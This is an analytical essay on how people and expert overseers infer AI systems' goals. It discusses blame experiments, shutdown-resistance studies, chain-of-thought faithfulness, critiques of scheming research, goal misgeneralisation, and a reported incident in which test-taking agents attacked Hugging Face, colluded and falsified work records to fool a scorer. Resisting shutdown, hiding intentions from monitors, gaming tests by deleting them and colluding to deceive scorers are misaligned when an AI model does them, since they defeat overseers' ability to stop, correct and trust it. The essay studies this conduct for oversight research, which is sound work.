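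The products didn't exist, so nobody could rely on their output. Many participants said they distrusted both products and had picked the one that seemed less bad. People can also read that a product "chooses" something without concluding that it has goals.

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) also measured what people believed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion, but presented language models as machines, tools or companions, following Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances. People who watched the companion video attributed mental capacities, such as having intentions, to the models more strongly than the other groups did.

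A second experiment with 604 people found the same effect nine months later. It also tested how people used a language model's answers when looking up facts. The machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. In the first experiment, that video had not changed people's beliefs about the model's mental capacities, so something else may have made them more careful, perhaps the reminder of how a language model produces text. Even if the companion video had increased reliance, the cause would be unclear, because that video changed beliefs about many capacities, including intentions.

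Attributing goals can also reduce trust. When robots offered money in the parking-space experiment described earlier, people gave more explanations in terms of beliefs and desires and were also more suspicious. The effect probably depends on which goal people have in mind. People have a reason to follow a travel assistant's advice if they think it is trying to find the cheapest flight, and a reason to doubt it if they think it is trying to earn a commission.

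### Who chose to rob the bank?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story in which a man, Henry Brown, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". He doesn't mention breaking the law, but the AI decides that the best way is to hack into bank accounts. Fifty people rated the AI and Brown from 0 to 100. They judged the AI to be more of a cause of the losses (80.4 for the AI against 42.2 for Brown), more blameworthy (78.4 against 45) and better able to foresee the outcome (67.9 against 38.1). Of the responses explaining these ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability and 20% mentioned autonomy.

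The second study compared three versions of the story, each read by a different group of just over 50 people. In all three, Brown wanted money for a political campaign.

| What happened | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown told the AI to hack the bank | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
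| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado conclude that people consider an AI more responsible when it acts more autonomously. But Brown's intent changes between the versions along with the AI's autonomy. When he orders the hack, the story calls him "a malicious user", and in the other versions he does nothing illegal. His higher blame when he orders the hack could come from his bad intent, the AI's lack of freedom, or both. People may also have blamed the AI less in that version because Brown looked so much worse by comparison. To separate these explanations, a study would need a story about someone who means no harm but leaves the AI no choice, such as a user who orders it to empty an account he wrongly believes is his own, and another about a criminal who asks only for money and hopes that the AI will steal it.

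We learn more about goals by comparing the other two versions. In one, the AI tries to get the money Brown asked for. In the other, Brown only mentions his political plans, and the AI decides for itself to seek money and influence. The AI received almost the same blame in both, so people seem to have cared that it chose to hack the bank, but hardly at all about whether the goal was its own. Brown also received almost the same blame in both versions, although in the last one he had not asked the AI for anything.

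Even the AI that followed Brown's order scored 47.4 for blame. People evidently hold an AI system partly responsible when someone uses it as a tool, though they wouldn't blame an ordinary tool such as a crowbar. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2025 study by Brailsford and colleagues, in which people tended to assign AI systems the greater share of responsibility in everyday collaboration.

### The same act by a human and by an AI

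The third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human hacked the bank. Combining its results with the second study's gives these average blame ratings:

| Role | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hack | 87 | 57 |
| Carried out an order to hack | 87 | 47 |
| Only asked for money | 50 | 26 |
| Was asked for money and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

People blamed the human at least 20 points more than the AI in every role. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think humans are freer to refuse an order. That fits the gap for carrying out an order, which is the largest, but explains less about the gap for asking for money. The human and AI ratings in each row come from separate studies, and participants in the role-swapping study were about seven years older on average, so the differences may not be due only to the roles.

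The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from its tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway, and Brown ordered the hack. People rated the company and Brown about equally as causes but blamed Brown more. In the other version, the company skipped the tests and Brown only asked for money. People rated the company and the AI about equally as causes. Compared with the second study, adding the company lowered Brown's ratings but hardly affected the AI's, even though Brown had also left the AI unsupervised this time. This is one reason it matters whether an explanation includes causal history.

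In the fifth study, a language model planned the hack and a separate agentic tool carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, people blamed the tool most (79), then the language model (70), and Brown least (28, down from 50 in the second study). If blame simply followed planning, the language model should have been blamed more than the tool it directed. But the story also described the tool as acting autonomously, so people may have thought it made some decisions of its own.

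### What did the robot know?

A harmful act doesn't always have harm as its goal. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 people a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis knew about the pollution in some versions but not in others. Either dry weather made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill.

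Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame much more than whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. When Jarvis knew, people blamed Jarvis for the harm and were more inclined to think that Jarvis wanted to pollute the water, but on average they still disagreed that Jarvis wanted to.

Stuart and Kneer didn't vary desire separately, because they thought it usually makes no sense to do something knowingly while wanting it not to happen. But people often knowingly cause side effects they don't want. A farmer can know that a fertiliser pollutes the water, wish that it didn't, and use it anyway to help the crop. Comparing a version in which Jarvis regrets the pollution with one in which Jarvis is glad of it would show how much an agent's goals affect blame, beyond the effect of what it knows.

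Unexpectedly, when people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the company, and less than they blamed a robot whose fertiliser had done no harm. The evidence for the second difference is fairly weak (p = 0.047 when the robot knew about the pollution and 0.078 when it didn't). Stuart and Kneer suggest that after real harm, people look for a human who can take responsibility.

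In the first bank study, people blamed the AI much more than Brown, but that study compared an AI that chose to commit a crime with a man who had made an innocent request. Stuart and Kneer compared a robot with a human who did exactly the same thing, as the role-swapping study did. The results are compatible if people blame an AI more than its innocent user, but less than they would blame a human in its place.

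Stuart and Kneer also offered people more cautious descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. People didn't prefer these for the robot any more than for the employee, which counts against the idea that they say a robot "knows" something only because they lack a better word.

### Do attributed goals cause the effects?

Both blame studies randomly assigned people to stories, so differences between versions within one study show that a story's details affect blame, but not that goal attribution causes the effect. For example, people could blame an AI that decides to hack a bank for breaking the law on its own initiative, without thinking much about its goals. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that perceiving a mind in an AI increased blame of the AI and reduced the accountability of the human involved, but perceiving a mind involves more than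 attributing goals.

A correlation between the goals people attribute to a system and how much they trust or blame it also wouldn't show that attributing goals causes trust or blame. People who think a language model has intentions may also think it is more accurate, and follow its advice for that reason. An experiment needs to change the goal people attribute while keeping everything else about the system the same. It should then check that people did attribute a different goal, and that they didn't start to think the system was more capable.

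Such a test could use the coding agent. Everyone would see the same figures for the agent's past performance and the same 20 reports from it, half of them wrong, and decide whether to accept or check each report. One group would read that the agent is trying to repair the program, another that it is trying to make the test suite pass, and a third would read only how it edits files and runs tests. If attributing any goal leads to over-reliance, both groups that read about a goal should accept more wrong reports than the third group. If the particular goal matters, the group that read about passing the test suite should accept fewer wrong reports than the group that read about repairing the program.

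A test of blame would have to vary the programmer's intent separately from the agent's freedom. An honest programmer could either mistakenly believe that a test is out of date and tell the agent to delete it, or ask for a repair and leave the method to the agent. A dishonest programmer who wants to hide a fault from a customer could give the same two instructions. In all four stories, the agent would delete the same test, with the same result. Half the copies of each story would include an extra sentence about what the agent was trying to achieve, to show whether its goal affects blame.

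## How do expert overseers infer an AI system's goals, and where do they go wrong?

The right way to stop a coding agent from deleting tests depends on the goal it was pursuing when it deleted one. Expert overseers have evidence about that goal that lay users lack. They can run the system hundreds of times under slightly different conditions, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and sometimes examine its internal computations. They still get goals wrong, because most behaviour fits more than one goal and experts are as capable of over-attributing goals as anyone else.

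### Do language models try to survive?

In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a larger version of the experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models each had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that its next request would trigger a shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

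OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when they told it that the shutdown instruction outranked every other instruction.

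A model might resist because it wants to go on existing. It might also resist because it wants to finish the maths problems and can't do so once it is off. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to separate these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. In their version, the model completed its task only by submitting all its answers at the end, so a model that obeyed the shutdown notice could never finish. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

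| What the model read | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| The task, then the shutdown notice | 7% |
| The same, with an advance warning that a shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| The same, with a statement that shutdown came before all other instructions, and directions for complying | 100% |
| The same, with the news that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped | 100% |
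| The original instructions, but with the shutdown request after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in about 500 runs each. The 7% in the first row makes Gemini look more resistant than it was, because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit its answers early. That figure can't be compared with Palisade's, which count only successful resistance.

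The last row is the most informative because a model that valued survival for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing the task as before, whereas a model that only wanted to finish would have none. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it was trying to finish the task. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it mentioned the need to complete its task or save its progress. Google DeepMind concludes that the models faced ambiguous instructions, and that this experiment is too sensitive to wording to reveal much about self-preservation.

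The "ambiguous instructions" explanation also attributes a goal to the model, so the dispute is about which goal it had. On this account, the model was trying to complete the task and was unsure whether the shutdown instruction took priority.

Palisade's researchers reply that they never claimed to have found a survival drive, and that they too attribute the resistance largely to something like a drive to complete the task. They give less weight to the fact that the right instruction makes the resistance disappear, because with enough searching, someone can find an instruction that removes almost any behaviour. It therefore matters how hard each side had to search, and Palisade's researchers say they came across the resistance almost immediately.

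There are also gaps in the DeepMind experiment. The instruction that raised compliance from 84% to 100% changed two things at once by setting the priority and explaining how to comply. Some earlier failures happened because Gemini treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown, which is a much more harmless kind of confusion. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also didn't test Grok 4, the model that had kept resisting after Palisade told it not to. In their set-up, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own.

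In the comments on the post, one reader argued that a model may well recognize that staying on would help it, and accept shutdown only because it gives more weight to explicit instructions. Such reasoning is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to stay running or gain resources. On this view, the experiment shows that instructions can outweigh the reasoning, which is little reassurance if the reasoning becomes stronger. Another commenter replied that a narrow version of the idea, in which a model protects itself to finish a particular task, is enough to explain the results, and that they provide no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

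If the model always prioritized clear instructions, none of the five conditions would reveal a weak preference for survival. To test for one, researchers could offer a model two equally good ways of finishing a task, one of which shuts it down afterwards, without saying which to use. If they vary the order and wording, a model with no preference for survival should choose each about equally often. They could also run a version where one option closes an unrelated program instead, to see whether the model merely avoids shutting things down.

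Thorstad adds that Palisade studied one task in which nothing terrible would happen if the model stayed on, so the results are weak evidence about a catastrophe. He also says that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, but this is true only of the runs that included an instruction to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

### Measuring how well a goal fits

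Experts can also put a number on how well a goal accounts for behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system is pursuing a particular goal with some degree of skill, and the other that it is choosing at random. For a single choice between n options, the formula is:

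MEG = max over β of the average of [ log p(d | s, β) − log(1/n) ]

p(d | s, β) = exp(β × U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′, s))

d is the option the system chose, s is its situation, and U is how well an option would serve the supposed goal. The sum in the second line runs over all the options. β measures how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is zero, the system chooses at random, and as β rises, it chooses the best option more often. The first line uses the value of β that best predicts the system's choices, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal. If there are several choices, their contributions are added together.

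MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best value of β is log 2, or about 0.69, because it makes the formula predict 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, which is −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19.

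A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and one that chose by coin toss would score zero. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident, even though it isn't pursuing the cheese.

The same formula shows why one kind of behaviour seldom identifies a goal. Suppose the coding agent can repair the program, delete the failing test or leave everything alone, and that it always deletes the test. Its score depends on which goal the overseer proposes, giving each goal a value of 1 if an option achieves it and 0 if not:

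| Supposed goal | Options that achieve it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Make the test suite pass | Repair, delete | 0.41 |
| Avoid repairing the program | Delete, leave alone | 0.41 |
| Get rid of the test | Delete | 1.10 |

The first two goals fit equally well. The third fits best only because it is the narrowest and so makes the most precise prediction. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated agent crossing a grid to a target area. Enlarging the area lowered the agent's score for its actual goal, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest squares and so appeared to want only those. An overseer who trusted the highest score would conclude that the coding agent dislikes tests. The overseer would learn more by locking the test files, since an agent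 that wants the suite to pass should then try something else.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system will seem at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. For example, if a model can affect whether the maths gets done only by staying on, its behaviour will fit the goal of staying on at least as well as the goal of doing the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore had to change the situation, moving the shutdown to a point where staying on no longer served the task.

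A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals, because the overseer may have measured the wrong things. And any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its supposed goal is to do what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. They tested the measure only on small problems and warn that it may be impractical for large ones.

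### What a system writes about its own reasons

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. This can suggest goals and beliefs that an overseer would never have guessed. In 33% of the runs in which Gemini failed to comply under the original instructions, its chain of thought included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle it was supposed to solve. Gemini failed to comply much less often after an advance warning, but 89% of those failures included the same speculation. An overseer who saw only the actions might have taken them for defiance.

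But the reasoning a model writes down may leave out what influenced it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, describe research in which models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint about the right answer, such as a note of what a person had chosen. The hint often led a model to change its answer, yet the model's reasoning mentioned relying on it in only 20% to 30% of cases. (Elsewhere in the paper, they give 20% to 30% as the share of cases in which the models failed to mention the hint. The lower rate of mention fits their account of why the finding worried people.)

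Some researchers have taken such omissions as a sign that models hide their intentions. Summerfield and colleagues object that nobody has worked out how often a model would leave out a hint without hiding anything. The written reasoning may be only loosely connected to the process that determines the answer, in which case a model could leave out the hint for the same reason it leaves out nearly everything else about how it works. The experiment still reveals a problem for overseers, because an explanation can be unfaithful without being deceitful.

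Training can make the problem worse. Summerfield and colleagues also describe work in which developers monitored a model's reasoning to stop it from cheating. The model seems to have learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning. Developers who penalise a model for writing that it plans to cheat may therefore get a model that still cheats but no longer writes down its plans.

Overseers can treat a model's stated reasons as a hypothesis and test it, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. Gemini's reasoning mentioned an unfinished task, so they removed the conflict with that task, and the resistance disappeared. If the reasoning had been irrelevant to the model's behavior, removing the conflict would probably have made less difference. Researchers could run this kind of check on a larger scale by showing people a model's explanation of one answer and asking them what the model would answer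 without the hint. If people who had read the explanation predicted no better than people who had not, the explanation would be of little use to an overseer, however sensible it sounded.

### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a system could in principle settle questions that behaviour leaves open. MacDermott and colleagues note that behavioural measures depend on the overseer choosing the right things to measure, and that two goals can match perfectly until circumstances change. Someone who understood the procedure a neural network had learned might be able to identify its goal, including in situations it had not yet met. In 2024 they thought this research was at an early stage and behavioural methods were more practical. They hoped to combine the two by applying their measure to goals defined over a network's internal states instead of events in the world.

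Finding information inside a model is easier than finding a goal. Suppose researchers discover a pattern of activity in the coding agent that appears whenever the test suite passes. Any competent coding agent would need to track whether tests pass, whether its goal was to pass them or to repair programs. The researchers would have stronger evidence if they could switch the pattern on while a test was still failing. If the agent then stopped work as though it had finished, the pattern would seem to function as a goal. If it went on to repair the program, the pattern was probably just information.

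Even this experiment could mislead, because switching on the pattern might make the agent believe that the program works, and an agent that wanted a working program would stop for that reason. The researchers would have to find separate patterns for "the tests pass" and "the program works", even though the two usually occur together.

Investigators can test their methods on a model deliberately trained to have a hidden objective, then check their conclusions against that objective. Success would be only partly reassuring, because a planted objective may be neater and easier to describe in a sentence than one a model picks up by accident.

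### The chimpanzee who signed "water bird"

Experts also have to guard against wanting a particular answer. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching sign language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Many people took this as proof that she could combine words to make new meanings. According to Summerfield and colleagues, nobody had counted how often such combinations would turn up by chance. A chimpanzee who spends all day signing near a lake will eventually sign "water" and "bird" together.

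The psychologist Herb Terrace, who had hoped for the same result with a chimpanzee called Nim, eventually recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. He also considered that the animals might have kept signing the names of things they liked until somebody handed those things over, a more mundane explanation that the enthusiasts hadn't ruled out. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

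Summerfield and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, think research on scheming is repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people don't want a system to have. They make four complaints about this research.

They complain that famous examples are often anecdotes. For instance, people often retell the story that GPT-4 lied to a worker it had hired online, but they seldom mention that a researcher suggested the hiring website and did the browsing.

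Many studies also have no proper control condition. In one, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. They presented this as a warning that models might deliberately underperform in tests, but the result is equally consistent with models following instructions.

The complaint about theory applies directly to the shutdown dispute, because researchers rarely say in advance what would count as scheming and what as following instructions. Summerfield and colleagues compare shutdown experiments to telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. The model might waver between the two, but nobody would conclude from this that it threatened humanity.

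Finally, Summerfield and colleagues object to words that attribute a mind without good reason. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations, and the researchers concluded that models often "know" when they are being tested. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, but that doesn't mean it knows where its own computer is. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly, since the performance reveals little about what the actor wants or will do in another play.

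The dessert comparison suggests a useful experiment, which is to test whether models disobey conflicting instructions about desserts as often as they disobey shutdown instructions. If they do, there is no need to suppose that they have a special attitude to shutdown. Disobeying shutdown instructions would still matter more in practice, because an overseer needs a stop instruction to work, and ignoring it does the same damage whether the model does so out of confusion or on purpose.

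Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible, and they acknowledge that some studies are already careful. Their analogy to ape language research is also limited, because AI researchers can run the same model a thousand times, while Terrace had one chimpanzee, Nim, whose trainers could not take back a prompt and try again. The ape researchers also lacked the kind of control condition that Rajamanoharan and Nanda used. Bias can also lead people to overlook unwanted goals, since a company with a product to sell has a reason to prefer "confusing instructions" to "unwanted goal" as an explanation.

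Refusing to attribute goals also has drawbacks. An overseer who sees only an ambiguous instruction will rewrite it and move on, while one who suspects the model was protecting its task will ask what else it might do for the same reason, such as hiding a mistake that would lead somebody to stop it. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post makes this argument, doubting that developers can write an instruction against every unwanted action that would help a model reach its goal. Bennett's point about animals searching for food also applies, since an overseer who won't mention a goal may have no other way to group a system's actions, and so no basis for predicting the next one.

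An overseer can attribute a goal without being sure of it, as long as it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the claim that "the model wants to survive" predicted that the models would resist even after the task was finished, and they didn't. The ape researchers' claims rarely led to predictions that could fail in this way.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

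In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work of three people who spent six days at OpenAI, concluded instead that the agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

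About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had begun to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. By then, they had found another way to produce the correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. If so, stolen answers would have been of little use, while information about the scorer might have helped them fool it.

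This belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found its answer. The agents could have passed by submitting what they had. An investigator who knew only how the scoring really worked would have struggled to see what the agents stood to gain from the attack. Thellman and Ziemke's proposed test, with the robot and the moved keys, depends on the same kind of false belief.

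The agents' other activities also fit the motive that METR inferred. Before the attack, they were already running several projects to mislead the scorer, because they thought it would reject the answers they had worked out. Heider recognized intentional action by an agent's trying another route when one is blocked. Here, the routes had little in common except that each might have led to a passing score.

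METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their private reasoning. It used AI systems to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and to label every motive each one expressed:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts at the tasks | 89 |
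| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents expressed between three and four motives each on average. Nearly all mentioned the scorer and most mentioned solutions, so the case for the scorer as the main motive depends more on another step, in which the AI analyst picked one primary motive for each agent. The analyst chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent could want records of earlier attempts to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had handled those attempts.

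METR's researchers didn't have time to carefully check the labels from their analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents. METR found that the analyst often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the analyst had lied. Small changes in the criteria also made a large difference to some results. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with the records of their own work, while earlier, looser searches put the figure at around half. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment.

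Another limit is that all 100 agents in the sample joined an attack that others had already started, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that began it. Many also had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

There is some reason to trust the agents' private reasoning more than usual. They worked hard to mislead the scorer about their actions but made no visible effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. METR also notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, which should make them less likely to learn to hide things there.

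METR could not test its conclusion as Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested theirs, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved. With access to the model, researchers could have given new agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the test, and told half of them that the scorer looked only at the final answer. If METR is right about the motive, we would expect most of that half to submit their answers and leave everything else alone. METR wrote that the agents' motive "seemed" to be about the scorer, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

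A reader commenting on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an account by one of the investigators, suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. This suggestion is compatible with METR's conclusion, since the agents wanted to understand the scorer to get a passing score, but it is harder to reconcile with the fact that some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks so that others could learn from the results.

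Some of those agents described their actions as altruistic, and another reasoned that it should "obey collective". The agents may have treated messages from other agents as instructions, much as the models in the shutdown experiments were weighing one instruction against another. One researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The sacrifice could therefore have come from concern for the others, obedience or a trained habit. METR could not say which, because the investigation's agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

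## What does an AI system's training history tell an overseer that its apparent goals do not?

An overseer who can study a system's training may learn which behaviours earned rewards, which other goals would have earned the same rewards, and whether the system was trained on tests like the overseer's own. This can change how much the overseer should conclude from the system's behaviour, though it doesn't directly reveal which goal the system ended up with.

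### The reward for goblins

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures increasingly often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to the training of "Nerdy", a personality that ChatGPT users could select. OpenAI had designed one reward to encourage this personality, and in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

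This history seems to meet Wright's conditions for a goal-based explanation. Mentioning goblins led to higher rewards, and the habit grew because of those rewards. A reward can explain later mentions, though not the one that earned it. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that training in general resembles natural selection, because both preserve what has had the right effects. Those effects can therefore explain why it survives.

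It is therefore fair to say that the models mention goblins because training rewarded it, but that doesn't show that they want rewards or even represent them. OpenAI gave this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, yet as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. A model that mentioned goblins to earn the reward would have had no reason to mention them without the prompt, provided it could tell that the reward didn't apply there.

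In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens the parts of it that recognise rubbish, look for it and put it away. The agent may then seek rubbish and have no interest in reward. Turner also makes the stronger claim that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value reward primarily for its own sake. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

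Gwern is surely right about some algorithms. Butlin describes one called R-Max, which keeps a table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each state. It then searches a fixed number of steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions. It is hard to deny that R-Max pursues reward. Nobody builds such tables into a language model, so an overseer would need evidence that training had produced something similar before concluding that the model pursues reward.

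Wright's conditions can also fit several goals at once. Suppose the coding agent learned in training to delete failing tests. Each deletion made the test suite pass, so the checking program reported a success and the agent earned the reward. All three effects helped keep the habit going, so "to make the suite pass", "to get a report of success" and "to earn the reward" fit equally well. The agent's behavior would distinguish these goals only if it could get some of these results without the others, for example by forging the report.

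### Does all training produce goals?

Butlin thinks only some kinds of training give a system goals. In supervised learning, developers supply the correct output for each input, as when an image classifier learns to label pandas. The classifier's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, so the classifier can't learn to produce one output for the sake of a later one. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions change its situation, and it has to learn which actions lead to later rewards.

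A method called Q-learning does this by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program adjusts its estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward for the action, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that deleting a test earns 10 and opening the test folder earns nothing. With a discount of 0.9, once the estimate for deletion reaches 10, the error for opening the folder is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate for opening the folder therefore rises, and the agent learns to open it because it can then delete the test.

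A language model that has only learned to predict the next word has no goals by Butlin's standard. Many models now also go through reinforcement learning, and developers may mix the two kinds of training. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it used for supervised training of GPT-5.5, and it describes how a model's own rewarded outputs can end up in such examples. GPT-5.5 may therefore have learned to mention these creatures partly by copying.

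### The coin at the end of the level

Even when developers reward exactly what they want, a system can learn a different goal that earned the same rewards in training. In new circumstances, it may then competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they call the first demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

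Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still competently reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

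The agent could have been trying to go right or to reach the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to go right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's learning, gave its highest estimates beside the wall. The presence of a coin made no detectable difference to these estimates, so they were tracking something other than the reward they were supposed to predict.

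An agent that heads right will often hit a coin by accident. In the follow-up *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time. The trained agent did only 3.63% better, perhaps just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. An overseer who only counted coins could easily have thought the agent wanted them.

Someone who knew how the developers had built the levels would have been less impressed by the agent's success in training, because the coin was always at the right-hand end and reaching it was no evidence for one goal over the other. The same knowledge suggests a way to test the agent's goal and a way to correct it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere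 in the last fifth of the level could then handle coins placed anywhere.

Later researchers have tried to prevent goal misgeneralization, which requires first confirming that it has occurred. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) scored agents on a substitute goal that was not rewarded in training. The results suggest that agents that did badly at the intended goal were still capable enough to pursue the substitute, so their failures weren't due only to incompetence.

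Reward hacking is a different failure, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its developers didn't want. The CoinRun agent earned little once the coin was moved, but a coding agent that deletes tests may earn as much as one that fixes the code. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that feedback can teach language-model agents to appear correct instead of completing the task. Over a long task, even a small difference between those goals can affect many actions before anyone notices.

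### What one good result is worth

In Langosco and colleagues' formula, the probability that a system has a particular goal, given its behaviour, is proportional to P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal). P(goal) is how likely the goal seemed before anyone observed the system, and an overseer can use training history to estimate it.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an overseer thinks the coding agent's goal is equally likely to be "do the task" or "pass the check". The overseer gives it a faulty program with a check that the agent can pass by repairing the program or by using a trick. An agent whose goal is to do the task sometimes lacks the skill, so it has a 0.9 chance of repairing the program. An agent whose goal is only to pass the check has a 0.2 chance, because a repair is sometimes the easiest way to pass.

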